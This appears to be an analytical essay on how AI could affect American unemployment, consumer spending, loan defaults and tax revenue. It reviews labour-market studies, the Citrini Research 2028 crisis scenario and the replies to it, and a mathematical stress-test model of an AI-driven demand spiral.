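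The formula gives a rough estimate of how AI could affect unemployment. Suppose AI eliminates a tenth of all jobs over five years, on top of normal turnover. That adds about 0.17 percentage points to the monthly separation rate, and unemployment rises from 4.8 to 5.3 percent if people still find work at the old rate. If the same losses come within a single year, it rises to 7.2 percent. If the job-finding rate also halves to 15 percent, unemployment reaches 10 percent on the five-year schedule and more than 13 percent on the one-year schedule. In this example, halving the job-finding rate raises unemployment more than losing the jobs five times as fast.

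Two labor markets with the same unemployment rate can also face very different risks. Suppose one has separations of 1.25 percent and job-finding of 30 percent, while the other has separations of 1 percent and job-finding of 24 percent. Both have 4 percent unemployment. If separations then jump to 2 percent in both, unemployment rises to 6.3 percent in the first and 7.7 percent in the second. This arithmetic underlies Barr's "delicate balance" of few layoffs and little hiring.

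The formula leaves out people who stop looking for work and graduates who never start, and AI could increase both groups.

### What slows adoption, and what AI agents might change

Price is no longer the main obstacle to using AI. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the cost of running some leading models has fallen by more than 99 percent. Participants in the IMF workshop blamed slow adoption mostly on regulatory uncertainty, compliance costs, reluctance to reorganise, and managers who do not trust the models or do not want to answer for the models' mistakes. Some work also requires a person to be physically present.

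Delays like these can last decades. Automatic telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but the last human operator in the United States kept her job until the 1980s, according to Chicago Booth. The Rajans add that customers want assurance of reliable service, which helps established firms keep their business even when their technology is outdated.

AI agents might shorten several of these delays. An agent can use the email, spreadsheets and job queues that a firm's staff already use, so the firm has less to redesign before it benefits. The firm also rents the agent by the month, so it doesn't have to wait for old equipment to wear out. Barhoumi and colleagues describe the end point as a "drop-in worker". Agents would help less with licensing rules, legal liability or physical work such as unblocking a drain.

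It is hard to predict how quickly firms will come to trust AI. Copies of a model behave alike, so one firm's good record or bad failure with a model is evidence for every other firm. If many managers are waiting for the same level of reliability, they may all adopt at about the same time once a model reaches it. Slow adoption so far is therefore only weak evidence that adoption will stay slow.

### How slowly workers have adjusted in the past

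The best-studied recent case of large-scale displacement is the growth of Chinese imports into the United States. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, covers the years 1990 to 2007. It divides the country into 722 local labour markets and compares those whose industries competed with Chinese goods to those whose industries did not. It uses Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to separate China's growing strength as an exporter from changes in American demand. An extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker lowered the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points.

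Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016) later estimated the total loss at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. That was less than 2 percent of American employment, spread over twelve years, yet many of the affected towns still had not recovered a decade later.

*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed individual workers through government records up to 2019. Total employment in the affected places recovered after 2010, mostly because young adults and immigrants took jobs in health care, education, shops and restaurants. Few of the former factory workers moved into those jobs, and few moved away.

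James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found something similar for telephone operators in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024). When American cities switched to mechanical exchanges between 1920 and 1940, later generations of young women were as likely to have jobs as before, often as secretaries or restaurant staff. But the operators who lost their jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid work or not working ten years later.

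Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) used Pennsylvania earnings records from 1974 to 1986 to compare workers who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs with similar workers who kept theirs. More than five years later, the laid-off workers still earned about 25 percent less. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) found that the loss is much larger when unemployment is high. Over twenty years, men who lost stable jobs in a mass layoff lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their former earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. Laid-off workers are therefore likely to lose more if AI causes many layoffs at once than if the layoffs are spread over time.

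Pay can also stagnate for a whole working class while the economy grows. Robert Allen calculated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Wages then grew faster than output per worker for the rest of the century. Gregory Clark's estimates show faster wage growth before 1840 than Allen's do, so historians disagree about how severe the stagnation was. On Allen's figures, it lasted about sixty years, longer than most people's working lives.

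Office workers may in some respects find it easier to adjust to AI than factory workers did to Chinese imports, because they have more education and savings and tend to work in large, prosperous cities with many other employers. But a laid-off furniture maker could look for work in a hospital or a warehouse that Chinese imports did not threaten, while AI could weaken many of the alternatives at the same time. The recoveries after the China shock and the automation of telephone exchanges also relied on young people entering growing occupations, and the evidence of harm from AI so far is strongest for young people.

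### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for about one in six American workers, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). They followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could in principle do or speed up.

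There was no widespread job loss in the sample as a whole. Employment grew by 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by 4 percent in the most exposed occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). That gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

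The gap comes from less hiring, not more layoffs. Young workers in exposed occupations were less likely to leave their jobs than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment of young people fell in occupations where users of the AI model Claude mostly hand over whole tasks, but not where they mostly use it to assist their own work. The harm falls mainly on newcomers, which fits the slow path of the IMF exercise.

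Whether AI caused the gap is much less certain. In firms with data back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the difference halved to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8 points, with a standard error of almost 6, so chance could explain it. Adjusting for education may remove part of the true effect, since language models are good at the sort of written knowledge colleges teach. But the smaller difference may equally mean that demand for graduates weakened for other reasons.

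Several other findings count against a simple AI explanation. Exposed and unexposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports that similar relative declines followed the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. It also cites research by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard in Denmark, where the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI. The decline should have been larger at those workplaces if AI were replacing young workers.

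The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data, which overrepresent large firms and occupations exposed to AI. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and warn against treating any single study as definitive.

Government records show the same broad pattern. Tucker (2026), a Census Bureau study that Meng and Chen summarise, found a 12.4 percent decline for workers aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. The hiring gap is therefore probably real. AI could account for anywhere from rather little to most of it, and the Danish result is a good reason not to assume the higher end.

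Two studies of new graduates appear to conflict. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates in the most AI-exposed subjects were 5 percentage points less likely to be employed at first and earned 13 percent less. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. The unemployment rate was nearly 2 points higher when it included those who wanted a job but were not looking, but it still showed no significant rise.

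Both results can be true. Fairlie and Wu averaged over all subjects, which dilutes an effect on a few of them. The Census Bureau paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors. A computer science graduate who works in a shop is employed, so these graduates are being reabsorbed, but at lower pay.

*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. This could mean that AI made workers more valuable. But average pay in an occupation also rises if firms hire fewer lower-paid junior workers, so the result does not rule out harm to newcomers.

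### How much job loss the data can exclude

Other research has looked for damage across the whole workforce and found little. The Budget Lab at Yale University measured how much the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, occupations exposed to it should account for a shrinking share of workers. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reported that the mix was mostly stable 33 months after the release. An update in early 2026 again found minimal effects and called anxiety about AI's present effect on jobs "largely speculative". The Budget Lab's director, Martha Gimbel, discussed the update in an interview with Charter.

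A study that finds no clear effect may mean that there is none, or that the data are too imprecise to show it. Meng and Chen tried to work out how much displacement could have gone unnoticed. In surveys from late 2024 to mid-2026, American workers used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours and estimated that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent. Each hour of use therefore saved a little over a third of an hour. As a benchmark, Meng and Chen took the case in which employers turn all the saved time into lower employment. They describe the response of employment as

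*change in log employment = −q × share of work time done with AI*

In the benchmark case, where employers turn all the time saved by AI into job cuts, *q* is 0.36. Meng and Chen re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison using the government's monthly household survey and found that the data are consistent with any *q* up to 0.39. A similar comparison by Bharat Chandar allows values up to 0.45, against a benchmark of 0.35. For an occupation that does 10 percent of its work with AI, Meng and Chen's benchmark implies employment about 3.5 percent lower, while the data rule out only losses above 3.8 percent. Employers could therefore have turned every saved hour into job cuts without these studies detecting it.

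Workers have saved little time, which limits the job losses this implies. If a *q* of 0.39 applied to the whole workforce, with 6.3 percent of hours saved, employment would be about 2.4 percent lower than without AI. Under Meng and Chen's assumptions, the null results are consistent with a loss about as large as the China shock, but not with one several times larger.

Those assumptions are demanding because they require every occupation to respond to AI use in the same way, and workers who leave exposed occupations to have no effect on employment in the others. Meng and Chen also made some of their choices after seeing results. Survey respondents report how long they use AI, so surveys can miss the hours that agents work unattended, and this problem will grow with time. Better estimates would need a direct measure of how long AI works in each occupation.

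### The American labour market in late 2026

The latest monthly figures are hard to interpret. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, though analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent because 178,000 people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year.

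Carl Weinberg, an economist Rainey quotes, calls the report "awesomely strong" and argues that employers want to hire but have run out of people. Job vacancies support that view. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that vacancies reached 4.6 percent of jobs in October, the highest rate since May 2024, with large increases in finance and professional services, where AI should be doing the most damage. But if workers were so scarce, employers should be bidding up pay, and hourly wages rose by 3 percent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 percent. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation, an explanation that would not involve AI.

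Layoffs remain rare. In October employers laid off 1 percent of workers and hired the equivalent of 3.4 percent, both unchanged from September. The share of workers who quit fell slightly to 2.1 percent, which Irwin takes as a sign that workers are less confident about finding a better job.

Announced job cuts look worse. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 75,321 in November, 71 percent more than in October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Employers blamed AI for 28 percent of them, and many of those employers were insurers and makers of consumer goods, not technology companies (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). The Chinese financial site 中财网 puts the cuts attributed to AI from January to November at 142,393, or 21 percent of the total (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026).

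Total announced cuts were 41 percent lower than in the same months of 2025. American payrolls have about 160 million jobs, so a layoff rate of 1 percent means about 1.6 million layoffs a month. The cuts blamed on AI over eleven months come to less than a tenth of that. Announced cuts are also plans, which can take years to carry out. Blumenfeld mentions that Procter & Gamble intends to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. And companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The spread of AI-attributed cuts to new industries is more informative than their total.

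California's unemployment insurance claims are a better source because the people who file them have lost a job. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) sorts these claims by the AI exposure of the claimant's occupation. It shows no statewide surge up to May 2026. But claims from college-educated workers in exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release and stayed high, and there was a sharp, lasting increase among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. In the September update, the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations fell by 4 or 9 percent, depending on the measure of exposure. The tracker misses most new graduates, who usually have not worked long enough to claim.

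### Labour indicators that separate the two paths

Unemployment, total employment and AI-related announcements are weak indicators on their own, because they can all look bad even in an orderly transition when many workers are changing jobs. The indicators in the table measure more directly whether displaced workers find comparable work.

| Indicator | On an orderly path | On a disorderly path | Latest US reading |
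|---|---|---|---|
| Job-finding by displaced workers | Most find work within months, even from exposed occupations | The rate drops and stays down while layoffs rise | About two-thirds of long-tenured workers displaced in 2021–2023 had jobs in January 2024; overall hiring was steady in October 2026 |
| Number of occupations weakening at once | Losses stay in a few occupations while others grow | Exposed and unexposed occupations shrink together | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in about 30 percent of the most exposed occupations and 60 percent of the least exposed (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) |
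| Re-employment pay | New jobs pay nearly as much as old ones | Large pay cuts that do not fade | No official monthly figure; new graduates in the most exposed subjects earn 13 percent less (*Graduating into Disruption*) |
| Ages affected | Harm stays among newcomers and then eases | Experienced workers start to lose jobs too | A 19 percent gap at ages 22–25 and still growing; none for experienced workers |
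| Hires against layoffs | Hires rise when layoffs rise | Layoffs rise and hires do not | Hires 3.4 percent, layoffs 1 percent |
| Unemployment claims from exposed occupations | Brief local increases | A sustained rise across regions and education levels | High for California's graduates and the Bay Area, with no surge statewide as of May 2026 (Hyman and colleagues) |
| Share of work hours using AI | Rises steadily | Jumps within a year or so | Up from 4.1 to 6.3 percent between late 2024 and mid-2026 (Meng and Chen) |

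Most of these readings fit an orderly transition, but those for young workers are an important exception. This is fairly weak reassurance, because AI still accounts for a small share of working time, and orderly and disorderly transitions could look alike this early. The number of occupations weakening at once is probably the most useful indicator to follow monthly. If employment fell among experienced workers in exposed jobs, and vacancies also fell in the occupations they would normally move to, that would be much stronger evidence of trouble than the gap among young workers widening further.

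The two indicators that most directly measure how fast displaced workers find new jobs are also the slowest. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys displaced workers only once every two years, so a wave of layoffs could come and go between surveys. State unemployment offices could track these workers more often using records they already hold. Unemployment claims show which occupation a person lost, and employers' quarterly wage reports show when that person starts work again and at what pay.

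## How lost pay could reduce spending and cause defaults

If AI succeeds quickly, job losses could also hurt people whose own jobs are safe. A laid-off accountant eats out less and puts off buying a car, so restaurants and car dealers earn less. To save money, they can use AI to manage with fewer staff. If enough people lose well-paid jobs, some miss payments on mortgages and consumer loans, and lenders take losses. The government also collects less tax on work just as more people need benefits.

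How much harm this loop does depends on whether each round is smaller than the last. Suppose firms cut $100 million of pay. Households spend 70 cents less for each dollar of pay they lose, and firms cut pay by another 50 cents for each dollar of sales they lose. The first cut lowers sales by $70 million, which leads to a second cut of $35 million, a third of about $12 million, and so on. The total is

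*total lost pay = first cut / (1 − a × b)*

where *a* is the spending lost per dollar of pay and *b* is the pay lost per dollar of sales. Here the total is 100/0.65, or $154 million, and the loop dies out. It would keep growing if *a × b* were more than 1. With *a* at 0.7, firms would have to cut more than $1.43 of pay for every dollar of lost sales. Firms in an ordinary recession have little reason to do that, because they need staff to serve the customers they still have. AI could change this if weak sales push firms to automate work they would otherwise have left to people.

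This calculation leaves out the $100 million that firms no longer pay their staff. The money goes to AI suppliers, shareholders or customers, and some of them spend it.

### The 2028 scenario

The best-known account of the loop is Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). Citrini, a small investment research firm, published it on 22 February 2026 as an imaginary memo from June 2028 and called it a scenario, not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the memo may have been partly responsible for a fall in share prices that week. The table lists the scenario's main fictional steps.

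| Date in the scenario | Imagined events |
|---|---|
| 2026 | Firms lay off office workers and profits rise. The S&P 500 index of American shares nears 8,000 in October, while job openings fall below 5.5 million |
| Early 2027 | AI agents compare prices for consumers, which cuts the fees of travel sites, estate agents and card companies |
| April to June 2027 | A rating agency downgrades $18 billion of software companies' debt, and the economy is already in recession |
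| July to September 2027 | New unemployment claims reach 487,000, and large software loans default |
| November 2027 | Share prices crash, and regulators move to make life insurers hold more capital against private loans |
| June 2028 | Unemployment is 10.2 percent, shares are 38 percent below their peak, and San Francisco house prices are down 11 percent in a year |

In Citrini Research's scenario, AI keeps improving and the chip maker Nvidia keeps reporting record revenues throughout. Citrini calls the process "a feedback loop with no natural brake" because firms buy AI to save money, so a recession would give them more reason to continue. In its example, a company cuts staff spending from $100 million to $70 million and raises AI spending from $5 million to $20 million, which lowers its total costs by $15 million.

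White-collar job losses would reduce spending unusually sharply because well-paid people do so much of it. Citrini Research says the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, and estimates that a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. That estimate looks high, because by Citrini's own figures white-collar workers account for about 75 percent of discretionary spending. If 2 percent of them stopped such spending altogether, the total would fall by 1.5 percent. The rest of the fall would have to come from job losses among the very best paid, or from employed people saving more because they fear losing their jobs.

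The scenario's first dated labour prediction was that there would be fewer than 5.5 million American job openings in October 2026. The actual vacancy rate that month works out at well over 7 million openings, so the prediction failed. But the same chain of events could start two years later, so the failure counts against the timetable much more than against the mechanism.

### The replies

Frank Flight (2026) replied two days later for the trading firm Citadel Securities in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*. According to AllMind AI's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral doomsday AI essay*, Flight argued that adoption follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again, and that the cost of computing power and energy limits it. Flight also pointed out that job postings for software engineers had risen by 11 percent in a year, as IBTimes UK's *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities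 Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction* reported, and that daily use of generative AI at work was stable.

Job postings from early 2026 cannot refute a scenario about 2027 and 2028, so Fortune (2026) went too far in writing that Citadel had systematically debunked it. Citadel's argument about computing costs is better. If many firms tried to replace their staff at once, they would bid up the price of computing, and people would again be the cheaper choice for some tasks. This would slow the replacement of workers, an effect that Citrini left out. How much it would slow replacement depends on whether suppliers can add capacity as quickly as customers want it, and the cost of running a given model has so far fallen very fast.

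Cheaper goods could also offset lost pay. If pay falls by 5 percent and prices fall by 6 percent, workers can buy slightly more than before. This helps people with large debts much less, because their payments stay the same. A household that earns $100 and pays $40 of it to lenders has $60 left. After a 5 percent pay cut it has $55 left, which buys what $58.50 used to buy, so the household is worse off even though its real pay has gone up. Cheaper goods also do little for someone who has lost their job.

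Lower prices could also create new demand for workers, which is known in the task model as the productivity effect. Xupeng Chen's *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) gives the example of legal and financial advice for people who previously couldn't afford it. Citrini Research anticipates this argument and answers that AI is also getting better at the jobs displaced workers would move to.

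Another objection is to "Ghost GDP", Citrini's term for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Citrini is right that machines buy nothing, but their owners can spend the income. Suppose $100 of income moves from workers to shareholders, who spend $15 on themselves and $85 on a new data centre. Total spending in the economy does not fall, but shifts from restaurants to electricians and chip makers, some of them abroad. In Citrini's own scenario, data-centre companies spend $150–200 billion a quarter on new equipment. Total spending falls only if the recipients save the money and no one else borrows and spends it. A central bank can encourage such borrowing by cutting interest rates, although that would be harder while inflation is high.

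### What the dispute turns on

Much of the disagreement is about whether weak sales would speed up automation or slow it down. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, modelled the case in which they slow it down in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*. In this "demand bottleneck", firms foresee that displaced workers will buy less, so it is no longer profitable to invest in automating the next task. Economic growth rises at first and later falls below its historical rate of 2 percent a year, and the economy stagnates but doesn't enter a runaway spiral. Labour's share of income shrinks, but less than in the BIS scenario in which AI drives explosive growth.

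The BIS model covers investment in new automation, which has to earn its money back from future customers, while Citrini Research mostly describes firms buying existing AI services to cut this year's costs. Both could happen at once, with developers investing less while their customers keep replacing staff. Citrini's account would gain support if, in a mild downturn, companies with falling sales increased their AI budgets and cut jobs faster than similar companies without such budgets.

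The dispute also depends on what displaced workers earn next. If most of them find comparable jobs within months, the first round of lost pay is small and the loop is weak. But if they compete for low-paid service jobs, pay in those jobs falls too. BIS found in June 2026 that large-scale displacement had not yet happened, although American industries more exposed to AI had faster productivity growth and slower job growth than the others.

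The last major assumption is that politicians will be slow to respond. A government can break the loop at its first step if it sends money to displaced workers before they use up their savings. In Citrini Research's scenario, politicians are still arguing in June 2028, more than two years after the layoffs began, which is possible but not certain.

### A stress test of the loop

Chen, an engineer at New York University, tried to turn the scenario's argument into a mathematical model. What follows applies only to the first version of the paper, dated 11 March 2026, because a different paper later replaced it under the same preprint entry. Chen presented the work as a stress test, an analysis of what would happen under harsh assumptions.

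The model follows labour's share of national income, which starts at 56 percent:

*change in labour's share = −(adoption × substitution) − β × margin pressure + new tasks*

The first term is the direct replacement of people by AI. Margin pressure is the gap between firms' expected and actual sales, as a fraction of expected sales. *β* is how strongly firms respond to that pressure by automating. New tasks add to labour's share. Lost pay lowers spending, which widens the sales gap, so firms automate more.

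Chen distinguishes three outcomes. Labour's share holds steady or rises if new tasks appear faster than AI takes over old ones. If they appear more slowly, it falls and then settles at a lower level, provided that AI capability grows more slowly than a threshold rate. Above the threshold it collapses towards zero unless the government steps in. The formula for the threshold is

*g\* = f′ × (1 − βc)/(βc) × (1 + ρ/(d × f′))*

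Here *c* is the share of each dollar of pay that households spend, *f′* is how strongly AI progress replaces labour, *d* is the share of automatable tasks that firms eventually automate, and *ρ* is the rate at which new tasks appear. The threshold is higher when the feedback is weaker or new tasks appear faster.

Chen models AI capability growing by 5, 20 or 40 percent a year, and reports a manageable decline at the slowest rate, a severe fall in demand at the middle one and an explosion at the fastest. By the model's formula, however, none of these rates should set off a collapse. With Chen's values of 0.30 for *β*, 0.85 for *c* and 0.15 for *f′*, the threshold for collapse is about 44 percent a year even if AI creates no new tasks, and new tasks push it higher.

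The proof has a separate problem. It gives the rate at which a small disturbance grows or shrinks as

*λ = −(d × f′ − ρ′ + βc)*

where *ρ′* is how much faster new tasks appear as AI improves. A negative *λ* means that disturbances fade. With Chen's values *λ* is about −0.37, so the loop dies out. A stronger feedback would make *λ* more negative and the economy more stable, which is the opposite of the paper's argument.

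Some of the model's assumptions also make a crisis more likely. Shareholders in the model spend 15 cents of each dollar of profit, while Chen cites estimates of 30 to 40 cents and acknowledges that the higher figures would weaken the feedback. Moving $100 from pay to profit lowers consumer spending by $70 in the model, but by only $50 if shareholders spend 35 cents of each dollar. Margin pressure, as defined in the model, disappears once firms expect weak sales, so the spiral continues only if sales keep falling short of what firms expect.

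Chen ran 2,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. In the median simulation, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers, but about 14 percent of the simulations ended with demand more than 30 percent too low. That share depends on the ranges from which Chen drew the values, so it is not a probability of crisis. In the 20 percent scenario, consumption falls by 5 to 12 percent over ten years. Chen compares this with the 5 percent fall in the 2007–2009 crisis, but that fall took only a year and a half.

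The paper also looks for early evidence in the pay of 22 occupation groups. Pay grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in the groups more exposed to AI. But pay in those groups had also grown more slowly between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI, and the additional slowdown was small enough to be due to chance.

Because of these problems, the model can't be used to estimate how likely a spiral is or how fast AI would have to improve to cause one. It is still useful as a list of what would have to be true for a spiral to happen. Chen also states in advance which observations would count against each part of the argument, and does so better than most writing on the subject.

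### From lost pay to missed payments

Americans have about $13 trillion in home loans, which lenders make assuming that borrowers will keep earning roughly what they earn now. Citrini Research worries about borrowers with excellent credit who put down 20 percent. In its scenario, their loans are sound when made and go bad later because their jobs disappear, unlike many mortgages before 2008, which went to people who could not afford them. One imagined product manager goes from a salary of $180,000 to earning $45,000 as a driver.

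Chen estimates how the risk of default grows as income falls:

*yearly probability of default = Φ(−ln(r)/σ)*

In this formula, *r* is income divided by debt payments, *σ* is how much income varies (set at 0.20), and *Φ* converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. For a borrower whose *r* is 1.5, the probability is about 2 percent. It rises to 18 percent after a 20 percent pay cut and to 40 percent after a 30 percent cut.

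An *r* of 1.5 means that debt payments take two-thirds of income, far more than most borrowers with good credit owe. If payments take 40 percent of income, *r* is 2.5, and even a 30 percent pay cut leaves the probability below 1 percent.

How the losses are spread matters more. If 100 borrowers whose payments are 40 percent of their income each lose 10 percent of their pay, the formula predicts almost no defaults. If ten of them instead have the product manager's fall in pay, from $180,000 to $45,000, and the rest lose nothing, it predicts that nearly all ten will default, even though the group has lost less in total. Arrears could therefore rise while average pay still looked healthy.

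The formula ignores savings, a partner's income, and the option of selling the house, and a sale lets the borrower repay the loan if the price is high enough. According to Chen, household losses would become a mortgage crisis only if the loss of income were lasting, it hit many similar borrowers together, and they could not refinance or renegotiate. A local collapse is not enough to cause one. House prices fell by 40 percent in Detroit when the car industry shrank in the 2000s, and by 30 percent in Houston after the oil bust of the 1980s. Many of Houston's savings banks failed, but neither bust by itself brought down the national mortgage market.

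Even the scenario stops short of a mortgage crisis. In it, mortgage arrears are rising in San Francisco, Seattle, Manhattan and Austin by June 2028 but are still well below 2008 levels. Citrini Research expects the fall in share prices to approach 57 percent if a mortgage crisis does follow.

### When AI undercuts indebted companies

Lenders could also lose money on loans to companies, even if no household loses income. Many software companies charge their customers for each employee who uses the product. A customer that cuts 15 percent of its staff cancels 15 percent of its licences. Another customer may demand a discount because its own programmers could use AI tools to build something similar in a few weeks.

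Debt can turn a modest fall in sales into a default. For example, a software company with $100 million of revenue, $70 million of costs and $20 million of interest to pay earns $30 million before interest, so it can pay comfortably. If revenue falls by 15 percent and costs stay the same, it earns $15 million and cannot pay. If the company also uses AI to save $10 million, it earns $25 million and can still pay. AI can therefore reduce a borrower's sales and its costs at the same time, and which effect is larger will differ from one company to the next.

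This matters to private credit funds because they have lent heavily to software companies that private equity firms bought largely with borrowed money. Repayment often depended on customers renewing their subscriptions each year. Citrini Research uses the example of Zendesk, which makes customer-service software. Two private equity firms bought Zendesk in 2022 for $10.2 billion, with a $5 billion loan based on its recurring revenue. In the scenario, AI systems answer customers' questions directly, Zendesk breaks the terms of its loan in September 2027, and the lenders value the loan at 58 cents on the dollar.

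Defaults like this need not spread. Many funds in the private credit market, which totals about $2.5 trillion worldwide, lock up their investors' money for seven to ten years, so they can wait for a troubled borrower to recover. But several large fund managers own life insurers and invest the insurers' money in these loans, which Citrini Research sees as a weakness. Suppose an insurer's assets are 12 times its capital and 5 percent of them are software loans. If those loans lose 42 percent of their value, as the imagined Zendesk loan does, the insurer loses 2.1 percent of its assets and about a quarter of its capital. It is still solvent, but its regulator may require it to raise new capital or sell assets in a bad market.

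Other funds allow withdrawals, which makes them more exposed to a loss of confidence. The ECB warned in November 2026 that rising leverage and pressure from investors who want their money back could leave investment funds short of cash.

Chen points out that private credit's high debts, loose loan terms and uncertain valuations predate AI and would also cause trouble if interest rates rose. AI adds a single shock that could hit many borrowers at once, including some that looked unrelated. In Chen's judgment, software sold by the seat, management consulting and travel booking are highly exposed, because much of their profit comes from saving customers the trouble of searching and comparing. Chen ranks legal services lower because of licensing rules.

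*Headwind or tailwind?* (Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues, 2026) used loan records to compare how banks in four large euro-area economies rated private companies' default risk before and after ChatGPT came out. Banks lowered their estimates by about 5 percent for borrowers in industries highly exposed to AI, equivalent to a cut from 2 percent to 1.9 percent a year. So the banks expected AI to help these industries slightly on the whole.

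Within each market, however, banks became less favourable towards the leading firms relative to their competitors. Leaders got relatively less credit, and more of their lenders left. The firms that banks had marked down later ran into more trouble than the average rating had implied. This is a warning for private credit, where software companies looked safe to lend to in large part because of their strong market positions. But Buchetti and colleagues studied ordinary bank lending in Europe, which may be a poor guide to heavily indebted American buyouts.

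### A smaller base for taxes on work

Governments that rely on taxing pay would lose revenue if income moved from workers to shareholders. In the scenario, labour's share of American GDP drops from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent, and federal revenue is 12 percent below official projections in early 2028.

How much revenue a government loses when labour's share of income falls depends on how much more heavily it taxes pay than other income. Suppose it collects 25 percent of pay and 15 percent of all other income, and labour's share falls from 56 to 46 percent of GDP. Revenue drops from 20.6 to 19.6 percent of GDP, a loss of about 5 percent, and the government would break even if AI made the economy 5 percent larger. With GDP unchanged, revenue would fall by 12 percent only if the government collected about 5 percent of other income instead of 15. The scenario's 12 percent loss is therefore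 plausible mainly because its economy is also in recession. It would also be plausible if shareholders could put off paying tax on their gains.

Government spending rises at the same time. Unemployment insurance usually pays for a limited number of months, on the assumption that people will find similar work. If they don't, a government with less money coming in has to either extend benefits or accept more hardship. Citrini Research expects national governments that borrow in their own currency to cope better than American states that depend on income tax. This seems right, since most states have to balance their budgets and would probably cut services or raise taxes during the downturn.

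### What the BIS and ECB papers add

*Intelligent financial system*, a BIS working paper (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024), treats all of these losses as parts of one problem. Finance is good at absorbing small shocks from the rest of the economy but can amplify large ones. In the paper's disruptive scenario, AI devalues labour and consumers default, new AI-based firms take revenue from older companies, which also default, and falling tax revenue raises doubts about government debt. The paper assigns no probability to this scenario. In its benign scenario, moderate productivity gains make debts easier to repay, but some workers and firms still have trouble with their loans.

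In the 1920s, machines displaced more than 10 percent of the American workforce from agriculture. Aldasoro and colleagues cite this as a precedent, arguing that the resulting mortgage defaults played an important role in the crisis of 1929. The case shows that displaced workers' debts can damage lenders, but machines were only one cause of the defaults. Crop prices had also collapsed after the First World War, and many farmers had borrowed to buy land while prices were high.

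On 18 November 2026, the ECB published a special feature, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026). One of the risks it raises, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), is that banks and funds could take losses through companies whose business AI is changing. A new ECB indicator shows that a sizeable share of companies face opportunities or risks from AI, mainly in information technology and finance. The indicator shows where lenders should look but is little help in estimating how much they could lose, because it also counts companies that gain from AI as exposed.

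The feature's adoption figures also don't settle the argument about speed. About 20 percent of EU businesses used AI in 2025, up 6.5 percentage points in a year, which suggests a gradual spread. But on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, the share of task-related conversations in which people handed over the work rose from 27 to 39 percent between January and August 2025. In the same issue of its review, the ECB warned that weaker demand for labour and higher energy costs could strain vulnerable households. Citrini describes defaults among borrowers who had been the safest, so arrears among vulnerable households would be poor evidence for the chain it describes.

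### Indicators of the chain

If lost pay led to defaults in this way, well-paid people and previously safe borrowers would get into financial trouble while output kept growing. In an ordinary recession, output falls and poorer households usually suffer first.

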